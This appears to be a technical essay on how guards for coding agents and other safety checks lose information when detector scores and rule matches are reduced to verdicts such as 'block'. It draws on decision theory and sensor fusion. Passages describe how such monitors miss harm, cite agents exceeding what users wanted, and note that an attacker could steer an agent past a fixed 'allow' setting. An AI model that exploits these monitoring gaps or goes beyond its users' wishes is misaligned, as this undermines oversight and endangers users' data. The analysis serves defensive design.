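# Information loss when detector outputs are converted into abstract actions for a downstream safety decision

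## How a detector's result becomes an abstract action

Systems that handle risky material or take risky actions often run an automatic check before the step that could do harm. A mail service scans a message before delivery, a social network scans a post before publication, and a guard on a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer) examines each command before it runs. In such a check, a detector looks for signs of danger, and often a separate component chooses the response. The message between them tends to be short. The detector may have produced a probability, a category, the name of a rule and the exact text that triggered the rule, but the other component may receive only "block", "review" or "destructive command".

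Losing detail in this conversion is often harmless. It does harm when two findings that call for different responses become the same abstract action, because the later component cannot tell them apart.

### From input to decision

The whole path looks like this:

input → detector → full result → mapping → abstract action → downstream decision

A *detector* examines an input and reports signs of danger. The input is a piece of text or, with agents, a proposed *tool call*, which is a request by the model to run a command, fetch a web page or use some other program. The detector may be a text pattern that looks for strings such as `rm -rf` (the Unix command that deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation), a trained classifier, or a second language model acting as judge.

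A detector's full result can contain a *score*, a *label* and a *rule match*. A score is a graded output, such as a probability of harm, before anyone applies a cut-off. A label is a named category, for example "credential exposure". A rule match records which pattern or rule fired and the evidence that triggered it, such as the matched text or the file path. Few detectors produce all three. A plain text pattern produces no score, and a classifier often produces no rule match.

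The mapping then converts the full result into an *abstract action*, a coarse representation that replaces it in later steps. An abstract action can be a type, such as "destructive shell command", or a *verdict*, which specifies a response (allow, warn, review or block). The *downstream decision* is the later choice that relies on the abstract action. A program, a model or a person looking at an "Approve?" button can make this decision.

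*Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, treats the path from proposed call to verdict as a single function, which in simplified notation is

$$v = D(t, a, s, p), \qquad v \in \{\text{allow}, \text{prompt}, \text{deny}\}.$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $s$ the state of the running system, $p$ the permission policy in force and $v$ the verdict. The inputs can combine in an enormous number of ways, but the verdict is one of three words, so many different calls must receive the same verdict however carefully the system is designed. A designer can influence which calls share a verdict and whether any other information is passed on with it.

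Widely used products work the same way. *Rules*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes rules that match the beginning of a command and assign it "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". When several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive decision. A separate test command prints that decision with every matching rule and any justification the rule's author wrote, so an administrator can see both the detailed and the reduced form. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a classifier reviews many commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, since version 2.1.208 the agent in most sessions receives the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" after a block, without a written explanation. The agent is then supposed to try an alternative without being told which rule its first attempt broke.

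### Why designers add the mapping

The main advantage of abstract actions is that one policy can serve many detectors. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform for AI systems, collects annotations that developers attach to their own safety checks, signals from model providers (such as a response stopped by a content filter) and keyword matches in tool error messages. A single engine converts all of these into "log_only", "warn" or "block". Because the signals differ in reliability, *Traccia* ranks them in three tiers of confidence, but "warn" alone does not indicate the tier.

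Converting detector results into abstract actions also keeps the policy short. If an organisation runs ten detectors with thirty rules each, a policy based on individual rule matches has to cover 300 cases and be revised whenever a detector changes. A policy based on eight action types needs only eight lines, which can stay the same even if every detector is replaced, as long as the new ones map onto the same eight types.

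Abstract actions can also reduce the work of connecting a detector to different systems. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a guard assigns each proposed action one of four risk levels, and the level determines the intervention, from plain permission at the lowest to blocking or replanning at the highest. The researchers deployed the same guard to Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, without changing the software that runs either of them. Operators can also change policy without changing the detector. *Jev-Guard* (2026) routes agent actions through a policy tree with 73 end points, and operators can edit the tree without retraining the classifier.

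Looking up an action type also takes almost no time, and anyone can check afterwards whether the outcome followed the policy. For these reasons, *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies rules on action types and file paths before slower checks.

These are good reasons, but none of them requires discarding the full result. In *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), a fast rule-based check stops an action outright when it breaks a hard rule, such as the rule against destructive execution without any sign of authorisation. In all other cases, the check passes the matched text, the codes of the rules that fired and some coarse hints about risk to a small language model, which uses them to judge the action.

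### Two deletions with one name

A guard on a coding agent might have two rules. Rule A fires on a recursive delete inside the project folder, and Rule B fires on one outside it. Both rules map to the abstract action "destructive shell command", and the next stage receives only that phrase. The table shows what each rule produced and what remains after the mapping; the names and scores are invented.

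| | Full record, rule A | Full record, rule B | Collapsed record, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | `rm -rf ./build` | `rm -rf ~/photos` | absent |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.94 | absent |
| Label | file deletion | file deletion | absent |
| Rule match | A: recursive delete inside the project | B: recursive delete outside the project | absent |
| Evidence | target is `/home/dana/shop/build` | target is `/home/dana/photos` | absent |
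| Abstract action | destructive shell command | destructive shell command | destructive shell command |

The build folder holds files that a compiler can regenerate in a minute. The photos may exist nowhere else. A sensible guard would let the agent delete the build folder and would stop it, or at least ask, before it touched the photos. The next stage cannot do that. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two full records, $m$ for the mapping and $\pi$ for whatever method the next stage uses to pick a response. Then

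$$m(r_A) = m(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(m(r_A)) = \pi(m(r_B)).$$

This holds for every $\pi$. If $\pi$ involves randomness, the two cases get the same probabilities over responses instead of the same response. Replacing a simple lookup table with a stronger language model, or with an expert who has plenty of time, doesn't change this if the phrase "destructive shell command" is the only information they have.

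A *collapse* is a mapping that sends several different detector outputs to the same abstract action. Two cases are *conflated* when they share an abstract action but call for different downstream decisions. Most collapses are harmless. For example, `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ./dist` produce different records, but they can share an abstract action without causing a problem.

Real guards distinguish between rule A and rule B. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) pairs `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which a guard should allow, with `rm -rf /`, which it should block, so that a system cannot score well by matching keywords. Claude Code has a list of "critical paths" that includes the root of the file system, the user's home directory, and the working directory with its parents. Anthropic explains that no standing permission can approve an `rm` command aimed at any of them. The list also covers `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`,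 because that command deletes from the root when the variable `DIR` is empty. The danger in these commands comes from the target, which an action type leaves out.

Which rule triggered a block can matter even when the verdict is correct. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two lists of blocking rules for the classifier. A user can override a `soft_deny` rule by directly and specifically asking for the action: "force-push this branch" clears a block on force-pushing, but "clean up the repo" does not. A `hard_deny` rule cannot be overridden. If a separate stage were responsible for honouring user instructions and received only "block", it could not tell which blocks it could lift.

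The points above assume that the next stage has no source of information other than the signal it receives. If it can go back to the original input, even a very coarse signal may do little harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that begins with a fast filter that outputs only yes or no. A reasoning stage runs only if the filter flags a command. It reads the same user messages and commands afresh, so it does not have to reconstruct anything from the filter's output.

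### Where detail disappears

A pipeline can lose detail at five points. Cutting a score at a threshold turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into "yes". Merging labels or rule matches puts rule A and rule B under one name. Reducing an action to its type keeps "shell command" but drops the path it will delete. Dropping history removes earlier steps that give a command its meaning, such as the user's request ten minutes earlier to clear out the photo folder. Passing only verdicts to later stages gives a reviewer "block" without the reasons for it. One pipeline can lose detail from the same command in several of these ways, and the guard with rules A and B does so in more than one.

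### Missed dangers and discarded ones

Suppose `rm -rf ~/photos` runs and deletes the photos. At least two quite different things could have gone wrong inside the pipeline, but the failure looks the same from the outside.

The detector may have *missed* the danger. Perhaps nobody had written rule B, or the command was disguised and the pattern did not match it. The full record then contains no sign of the danger, and the remedy is a better detector.

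Another possibility is that the detector worked and the mapping discarded what it found. Rule B fired and the record contained the path and a score of 0.94, but the mapping reduced all of it to "destructive shell command". The policy allowed commands of that type because developers clear build folders all day and had complained about the prompts. A better detector would not have saved the photos, because the mapping would have discarded its results too. The same mapping can also cause harmless commands to be blocked. If the policy blocks every "destructive shell command", the agent cannot clear the build folder. An engineer who mistakes this for a false alarm by the detector may spend a week retuning it, even though it scored the command at only 0.06.

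Telling the two failures apart requires a copy of the full record from before the mapping. If an organisation logs only abstract actions, both failures produce the same log entry, so the loss of information that caused the accident also prevents the organisation from identifying the cause.

Some harmful actions get through for reasons other than the detector missing them or the mapping losing information. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, argues that many failures are not classification errors alone, and lists failures of execution policy, poor management of state and unsafe exposure of privileges among the causes. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter by itself let 6.6% through, and the full pipeline let 17% through. The reasoning stage runs only on commands that the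 filter has flagged, so the difference of about ten percentage points (some five actions) consists of commands that the filter flagged and the reasoning stage released. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, the force-push or the deletion, but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent, even though it had the information it needed to judge this. Fifty-two actions is a small sample, and the figures come from the company's own tests with an earlier classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

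Information can also be lost before detection starts. Anthropic's Claude Code withholds the output of earlier commands from its classifier so that hostile text in a file or on a web page cannot manipulate it. If the value of the variable in a command such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` came only from earlier output, the classifier cannot tell whether the target is inside or outside the project, and therefore whether rule A or rule B applies. A better classifier or a finer mapping would not help, because neither would receive the path. Claude Code blocks these deletions by default until the user names the exact path or the agent reruns the command with the path written out.

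## When lost detail changes a decision, and what the change costs

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much a stage that receives only "destructive shell command" can learn about the danger. Statistical decision theory measures how much the missing detail worsens the stage's decisions, which is sometimes not at all. The effect depends on how often each kind of case occurs, how likely each is to cause harm, and how bad each possible mistake would be.

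### Later processing cannot restore what the mapping removed

Let $Y$ be the fact that matters, here whether a command would cause harm if it ran. Let $R$ be the detector's full record and $A = m(R)$ the abstract action. Let $D$ be anything that the next stage works out from $A$, such as a risk estimate, a written analysis or a decision. If the next stage sees only $A$, these four form a chain:

$$Y \to R \to A \to D.$$

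This is a *Markov chain*, in which each link depends on earlier ones only through the link just before it, so once $A$ is known, $R$ and $Y$ don't help predict $D$.

*Mutual information*, written $I(Y;R)$, measures how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The *data processing inequality* then gives

$$I(Y;D) \le I(Y;A) \le I(Y;R).$$

Xie states the result in lecture notes for a university information theory course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." $A$ carries as much information about harm as $R$ does only if the rest of the record adds no information about harm once $A$ is known.

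A stronger language model in the next stage can use $A$ better and bring $I(Y;D)$ closer to $I(Y;A)$, but it cannot raise $I(Y;D)$ above $I(Y;A)$.

The inequality applies only when $D$ depends on $A$ alone. If the next stage can reread the original command, as the reasoning stage in Claude Code's auto mode can, the limit $I(Y;A)$ does not apply. How much rereading helps depends on how capable the reader is. Mutual information does not measure the effort of decoding, so a command in an obscure encoding carries as much information as the same command in plain text, but a small model may be unable to decode it. A detector that decodes the command and passes on a short label may therefore help a great deal, even though it adds no mutual information.

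The value of a detail is harder to judge when the next stage has only some of the other evidence. Suppose a detector records which database a command would delete, but the mapping passes on only "database deletion". The name alone might not help the next stage. If that stage later gains access to a list of the databases that customers are using, it would need both the name and the list to tell whether the command would delete one of them. An engineer who checked the value of the name before the list existed would have concluded that it was safe to drop.

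### Why the full record is never worth less

Mutual information measures information in bits, regardless of its consequences. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) instead develops a comparison based on decision losses, from an idea he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An *experiment* here is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, such as a detector alone or a detector followed by a mapping.

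Any method of choosing actions from the signals gives a list of expected losses, one for each possible state. Blackwell calls one experiment *more informative* than a second if every list attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. This must hold for every set of available actions and every assignment of losses to them, so the standard is very demanding.

A full record always meets this standard when compared with its own collapsed version. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give a short argument for this in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. A stage that has the full record can apply the mapping itself and respond exactly as it would have responded to the abstract action. Its best result therefore cannot be worse, however serious each kind of error is and however common each kind of case is. The argument also covers mappings that add random noise. Processing a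 signal in this way, with or without noise, is called *garbling*, and a collapse is a garbling without noise.

It is much harder to prove the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two states, which is enough when the states are "harmful" and "harmless". Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to any number of states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the restriction on outcomes. He also found that, with two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which in a safety check are false alarms and misses. One signal is more informative than another if it allows a miss rate at least as low at every false-alarm rate.

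*Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) later brought these results into machine learning. It states the easy direction separately, as an "information processing theorem" that holds for any loss function and any prior probabilities.

All of this assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows the relevant probabilities, always picks the response with the lowest expected cost, and can read the record without spending any time or effort. People and models that handle detail badly can make worse decisions when they are given more of it.

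The guarantee also covers only what happens after detection. Changing the input before it reaches the detector can improve decisions. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a channel that transmits one of two states without error and gets the other wrong a tenth of the time. Swapping the two states before they enter the channel raises the expected utility from 1.4 to 1.45, because the errors then affect the state where they reduce utility less.

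Blackwell's ordering also does not rank two different collapses. Suppose a detector produces three findings equally often, with chances of harm of 2%, 30% and 90%. Harm carries a loss of 100, and the next stage can allow or block. The table gives the mean loss per case for two values of the loss from blocking.

| What the next stage receives | Blocking costs 10 | Blocking costs 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
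| All three findings kept apart | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| 2% and 30% merged | 10.0 | 27.3 |
| 30% and 90% merged | 7.3 | 34.0 |

The 30% case should be grouped with the 90% case and blocked if blocking does little harm, but grouped with the 2% case if blocking does a lot of harm. Neither mapping is better in both situations, so Blackwell's ordering does not rank them. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that many pairs of experiments are unranked in this way and proposes a looser ordering that can rank more of them, based on the worst-case ratio between the values of the two signals. In practice, though, someone has to specify how harmful each kind of error is before choosing between two mappings.

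A signal that carries more bits about the state can still lead to worse decisions. Another example from Rauh and colleagues has three possible states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the second state, the other earns 1 in the third, and neither earns anything in the first. With the probabilities they give, one signal carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state and another about 0.31, but the expected reward is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second. Much of the information in the 0.66-bit signal is about whether the first state holds, and in that state the choice of action makes no difference.

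### What it costs to merge rules A and B

The two deletion rules from the previous section (A for targets inside the project folder, B for targets outside it) give a case small enough to calculate in full. Suppose rule A produces 90% of the matches, and 2% of its matches would cause harm if the commands ran. Rule B produces the other 10%, and 60% of its matches would cause harm. These percentages are invented. The harm rates are averages over all the commands a rule catches, so a particular command can be much safer or more dangerous than its rule's average.

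Suppose allowing a harmful command causes a loss of 100, and allowing a harmless one causes none. Blocking any command causes a loss of 10 because it interrupts work. If $p$ is the chance that a command is harmful, the average loss is $100p$ for allowing it and 10 for blocking it, so blocking is better when $p$ is above 10%.

With the rule known, the next stage allows rule A's matches at an average cost of 2 and blocks rule B's at a cost of 10. The mean cost per match is

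$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8.$$

With only "destructive shell command" to go on, the next stage faces the average chance of harm:

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.078.$$

That is 7.8%, which is below the 10% threshold, so allowing everything has the lowest mean cost, at 7.8 per match. If the rule's name is passed on, an ideal decision-maker can reduce the mean cost to 2.8. The difference, $7.8 - 2.8 = 5.0$ per match, is the *value of information* for the rule's name.

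Over 1,000 matches, 78 harmful commands run if the next stage allows everything. If it receives the name of the rule that fired, it blocks 100 commands, 60 harmful and 40 harmless, and 18 harmful commands run. The detector's rules fire on the same commands in both cases, so the extra 60 harmful commands run only because the mapping removed the rule's name.

Suppose that each rule produces half the matches, perhaps because the agent has started to work across several folders. The average chance of harm rises to 31%, and the best policy for the abstract action is to block everything, at a cost of 10. With the rule known, the mean cost is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$. The collapse now adds 4.0 to the mean cost per match, all of it from blocking rule A's mostly harmless commands. It now leads to needless blocking instead of missed harm, even though the mapping and the detector are unchanged.

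Raising rule A's chance of harm to 20% removes the loss. Both rules are then above the threshold, so the next stage should block every match whether or not its input identifies the rule.

| Chance of harm, A | Chance of harm, B | Matches from A / B | Best policy for the abstract action | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule | Cost of the collapse |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 60% | 90 / 10 | allow all | 7.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
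| 2% | 60% | 50 / 50 | block all | 10 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 60% | either mix | block all | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The collapse therefore worsens the decision only when the threshold falls between the two rules' chances of harm, because only then do the rules call for different choices. With the original chances of 2% and 60%, that happens whenever the cost of blocking is more than 2 and less than 60. In the last row, rule B is still three times as dangerous as rule A, and someone investigating an accident might well want to know which had fired, but the difference doesn't affect the choice between allowing and blocking.

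The loss from merging is largest when the merged group is exactly at the threshold. Here that happens when rule B produces about 14% of the matches, and the loss is about 6.9 per match. At that point the two responses are equally good on average, so the next stage has no basis for choosing between them, although almost every match has a clearly better response.

These calculations favour the collapsed signal because they assume that the next stage always adopts the best policy for the current mix. If an administrator chose "allow" when the mix was 90/10 and did not revisit the setting, the mean cost at 50/50 would be 31, compared with 6 when the rule is known. A policy that allows rule A's matches and blocks rule B's would not have needed revision, because each rule's chance of harm stays on the same side of the 10% threshold however common the rule is. An attacker who can steer an agent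 towards the more dangerous commands can exploit the fixed "allow" setting without evading the detector.

One way to guard against missed harm is to approve a group only if everything in it is safe. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) describes a method that does this. To check a system with infinitely many possible states, such as a self-driving car, engineers divide the states into a finite number of cells and follow the system's possible paths from cell to cell. They construct the cells so that these abstract paths include every real one, so if no abstract path enters an unsafe region, the real system doesn't either. Very coarse cells make the answers useless but not dangerous. With a single cell, the abstract paths cover everything, and the method cannot certify any system that has an unsafe region.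 Finer cells give better answers but take more computation.

For rules A and B, the same caution means blocking every destructive shell command because some are harmful. At the original mix, this raises the average loss per match from 7.8 to 10, and the loss due to the collapse from 5.0 to 7.2. An organisation might accept that if it doubts its estimate of 100 for the loss from harm, but it would still do better to pass along which rule matched.

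### The general formula

The same calculation works for any number of records, abstract actions and responses. Write $C(d,r)$ for the expected cost of response $d$ when the full record is $r$. The value of the lost detail is

$$V = \sum_a P(a)\left[\min_d \sum_r P(r\mid a)\,C(d,r) \;-\; \sum_r P(r\mid a)\,\min_d C(d,r)\right].$$

For each abstract action $a$, the first term inside the brackets is the cost of the best single response to the whole group, and the second is the cost of choosing the best response to each record separately. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one response is best, or tied for best, for every record in the group. For rules A and B at the original mix, there is only one group, so the formula gives $7.8 - 2.8$.

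Estimating $C(d,r)$ is the difficult part in practice. A log of full records shows how often each rule fires, but not whether a blocked command would have caused harm. If a guard has always blocked rule B's matches, someone has to review a sample of them by hand, or run them in an isolated copy of the system, to check the 60% figure.

Sometimes a team has to choose the mapping before anyone has settled the loss function. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) studies $V$ under the name *excess risk* and shows that it is zero for every loss function only if the abstract action is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the rest of the record has no bearing on $Y$ once $A$ is known. The two deletion rules would meet this condition only if their chances of harm were identical. Even 2% and 3% would fail, because some loss function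 puts the threshold between them.

They also construct a statistical test of this condition. Within each group, it compares how often each combination of record and outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Under mild conditions, the test eventually stops making errors as the sample grows, but nobody can tell from the data when it has reached that point. The test is also rather strict for this purpose, since it would eventually flag the merger of a 20% rule with a 60% rule even though that merger adds no loss at the current penalty for blocking.

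A softer requirement is that $V$ should be small for a broad class of costs. Györfi and colleagues bound it using the mutual information that the mapping destroys. In a form that lets the spread of costs depend on the true outcome, the bound is

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(Y)]\,\bigl(I(Y;R)-I(Y;A)\bigr)},$$

with information measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). The quantity $\sigma^2(y)$ reflects how widely the cost of the best full-record policy can vary when the true outcome is $y$. If that cost always lies within a known interval, a quarter of the interval's squared width will do.

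With the original figures, the mapping destroys about 0.118 units of information. The best policy costs either 10 or 100 when a command is harmful and either 0 or 10 when it is harmless, so $\sigma^2$ is 2,025 for harmful commands and 25 for harmless ones. The average is 181, which gives a bound of about 6.5, not far above the true loss of 5.0. If we knew only that costs lie between 0 and 100, the same formula would give a much looser bound of about 24. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) replaces mutual information with other measures of the difference between distributions and obtains tighter bounds in some of its examples. Its results also cover mappings that add noise.

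Such bounds can rule out large losses, but they do not replace calculating $V$ when the costs are known. Suppose rules A and B are equally common, with a 12% chance of harm under A and 99% under B. Merging them destroys about 0.69 bits, four times as much as in the original example (0.17 bits). But if blocking costs 10, the merge does not raise the expected cost, because blocking is still the better action under both rules.

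When a pipeline applies several mappings in a row, their costs add up. If a record $R$ is first reduced to the name of a rule, $B$, and then to an action type, $A$, the total loss is

$$L^*(Y\mid A) - L^*(Y\mid R) = \bigl[L^*(Y\mid A) - L^*(Y\mid B)\bigr] + \bigl[L^*(Y\mid B) - L^*(Y\mid R)\bigr],$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest mean cost that is possible with the information after the bar. Neither bracket can be negative. The split shows an engineer which mapping to repair, but the figure for each one depends on what the earlier mappings have left. If an early step has already merged the dangerous cases with the safe ones, a later step may appear to cost nothing, and repairing that later step alone will save nothing either.

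## Scores cut to yes or no

In many pipelines, the first mapping is a cut-off on the detector's score. The detector computes a probability of harm, compares it with a fixed number, often 0.5, and passes on only "yes" or "no".

Cutting a score to yes or no need not make decisions worse when there is one detector and two possible responses. Under the losses used for the deletion rules, blocking has the lower expected loss when the chance of harm is above 10%, so a calibrated score cut at 0.1 leads to the same decisions as the score itself. The cut leads to worse decisions when someone chose it for a different purpose, or when the next stage has to combine the result with other evidence.

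### What the cut removes

A "yes" does not show how far the score was above the cut-off, so the next stage can't rank the cases it receives. A reviewer with time for 20 of 200 flagged commands has no way to pick the worst 20. The next stage also can't set its own balance between misses and false alarms.

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful inputs follow the same distribution shifted up to a mean of 2. (The scores are not probabilities, so they can fall outside the range 0 to 1.) A threshold of 1 catches 84% of harmful inputs and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless ones. Suppose another team can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs. If it has the scores, it can raise the threshold to 2.33 and still catch 37% of harmful inputs. If it has only the yes-or-no verdicts, the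 best it can do is act on about one in 16 alarms, chosen at random, which catches 5% of harmful inputs.

Something similar happens with real guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of them on several public datasets. They measured how well each model ranks unsafe text above safe text across all cut-offs (100 is perfect). They also measured its F1 score at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. On a dataset of model replies called SafeRLHF, Google's ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 for ranking but only 26.2 for F1. About half of those replies are unsafe, so an F1 that low means the model missed most of the unsafe ones. A lower cut-off would have caught many more, but a later stage that receives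 only the verdicts cannot apply one.

On XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts with alarming words, the same model ranked prompts less well (82.6) but had a much better F1 (70.8) at the same cut-off. A fixed cut-off can work well for one kind of input and fail badly on another.

### How much information one bit keeps

A standard result applies when the outputs of many weak detectors are pooled. Let each detector's score be $X = \theta + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is the strength of the danger signal, close to zero, and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Fisher information*, written $I$, measures how precisely $\theta$ can be estimated from the data. With $n$ independent scores, the variance of the best estimate is about $1/(nI)$. For the full score, $I = 1/\sigma^2$.

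Now cut the score at zero, the midpoint of the noise. The probability of a "yes" is $p(\theta) = \Phi(\theta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Fisher information in a yes-or-no report is

$$I_{\text{bit}} = \frac{p'(\theta)^2}{p(\theta)\,(1-p(\theta))}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, $p$ is 1/2 and its slope is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so

$$I_{\text{bit}} = \frac{1/(2\pi\sigma^2)}{1/4} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

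Cutting a score to one bit, yes or no, keeps $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information. About 157 detectors that report only yes or no are needed to match the precision of 100 that report scores, because $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) calls this a long-standing result in signal processing, where engineers write it as a loss of 1.96 decibels. *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output* (2010) derives the same factor and notes that it agrees with earlier results for mutual information.

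The result assumes a weak signal, normal noise of known size, detectors whose errors are independent, and a cut at the midpoint. Safety systems rarely use that cut because it raises a false alarm on half of all harmless inputs. If the cut is $c$ standard deviations above the midpoint, the share of information kept is $\varphi(c)^2 / [\Phi(c)(1-\Phi(c))]$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function.

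| Cut above midpoint (standard deviations) | False-alarm rate | Information kept | Yes-or-no detectors needed to replace one score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 7% | 14 |

So one bit keeps at most 64% of the information in this setting, and a detector tuned for rare alarms may discard ten times as much information as it keeps. *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs* (2023) likewise finds that the loss from one-bit measurement grows rapidly as the threshold moves away from the centre.

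One or two more bits recover most of the lost information. A two-bit report with cuts at the midpoint and about one standard deviation on either side keeps 88% of the information, and a three-bit report with eight well-chosen levels keeps about 97%. These figures don't apply to strong signals. If harmful and harmless scores hardly overlap, a cut between them loses almost nothing.

There is also an exception in communication theory. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (2012) shows that a one-bit receiver with an off-centre threshold can avoid the loss of capacity altogether when the signal is very weak. This works because the sender can design the signals to suit the threshold, but the designer of a safety check cannot control what dangerous inputs look like.

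### Three weak warnings

The information lost by cutting scores to yes or no too early is easiest to see when several detectors examine the same input. A detector's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of its finding if the input is harmful, divided by the probability of the same finding if the input is harmless. If the findings are independent given whether the input is harmful, multiplying the prior odds of harm by all the detectors' ratios gives the updated odds.

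Suppose 1% of inputs are harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Three detectors each alarm only at a ratio of 20 or more. On one input, each of them finds a ratio of 10, so all three report "no". With the ratios themselves, the next stage could calculate

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 10.1,$$

which is a 91% chance of harm. On another input, each detector finds a ratio of 0.1. The combined ratio is 0.001 and the chance of harm is about 0.001%, but the next stage again receives three "no"s.

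Each detector's answer is correct given its own evidence, because a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance of harm from 1% to only 9.2%, below the 10% at which blocking is worthwhile. The error arises because each detector reduces its score to yes or no before the scores are combined.

The result depends heavily on the detectors being independent. If the second and third detectors only repeat the first, perhaps because all three react to the same suspicious phrase, their findings add nothing and the chance of harm stays at 9.2%. If the detectors partly overlap, the next stage has to recalculate each ratio given the findings before it. For example, if the second detector then adds a factor of 3 and the third a factor of 2, the combined ratio is 60 and the chance of harm is 38%. Multiplying the three reported ratios would overestimate the danger in either case, so passing on scores helps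 only if the next stage makes some allowance for overlap between detectors.

Correlated noise also limits how much extra detectors can make up for a harsh cut. If the noise in every pair of detectors has a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of full scores carries only as much information about $\theta$ as five independent ones.

### Hard, soft and few-bit reports

Engineers have studied this problem for decades as *distributed detection*, mostly for networks of sensors that report to a central computer called the fusion centre. A sensor can send only its yes-or-no decision (a *hard* report), its measurement or likelihood ratio (a *soft* report), or something in between, such as a quantized value of a few bits.

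For hard reports, the best way to combine the decisions of independent sensors is a rule named after Chair and Varshney, one of several that Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, survey. Let $d_i$ be the share of harmful inputs on which detector $i$ alarms, and $f_i$ the share of harmless ones. The rule calculates the log-odds of harm as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})} + \sum_{\text{alarms}} \log\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{no alarm}} \log\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

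and compares the total with a threshold, which is zero if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A reliable detector therefore gets more weight than a poor one, unlike in a majority vote.

Suppose each of the three detectors alarms on 60% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones. The chance of harm is 9% if one detector alarms and 94% if two do, so a guard that blocks above 10% should block only when at least two alarm. Across all inputs that get three "no"s, the average chance of harm is 0.07%, and no rule can do better than use that average if it has only the yes-or-no reports. But the input with three likelihood ratios of 10 also gets three "no"s, and its chance of harm is 91%.

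The cut-offs can also be improved. With a cut-off at a ratio of 5, that input would have produced three alarms. The right cut-off for a detector working alone is generally not the right one for the same detector in a group, because it depends on what the other detectors do and how the fusion centre combines their reports. It also depends on how reliably the reports are transmitted. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) finds that sensors with one-bit reports should lower their cut-offs as transmission errors become more common.

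Tsitsiklis showed that when sensors are independent given the truth, the best short report divides the range of possible likelihood ratios into intervals and states which one the sensor's ratio falls in. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*. With the rest of the system held fixed, the expected loss from sending a given message is a linear function of the likelihood ratio. The sensor should send the message with the lowest expected loss, and any one line can be lowest only over a single interval.

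An optimal set of cut-offs provably exists, which earlier work had assumed. With few sensors, the best design may give identical sensors different cut-offs, but in the limit of very many sensors a common rule is enough. When sensors are dependent, however, cutting the likelihood ratio into intervals may not be optimal, and no general method finds the best rule in a practical amount of time. Detectors trained on similar data or built from the same base model are probably in this harder case.

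Abdelkader and colleagues explain that wireless sensors usually send quantized decisions because transmission power and bandwidth are limited. When the signal is weak, it can be better to divide a fixed number of bits among more sensors than to send finer reports from fewer. In the normal model above, 100 one-bit reports carry as much information as 64 full scores, but 50 two-bit reports carry only as much as 44. *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014) proves that identical one-bit reports are optimal for normal observations when the variance of the quantity being estimated is at most about half that of the noise.

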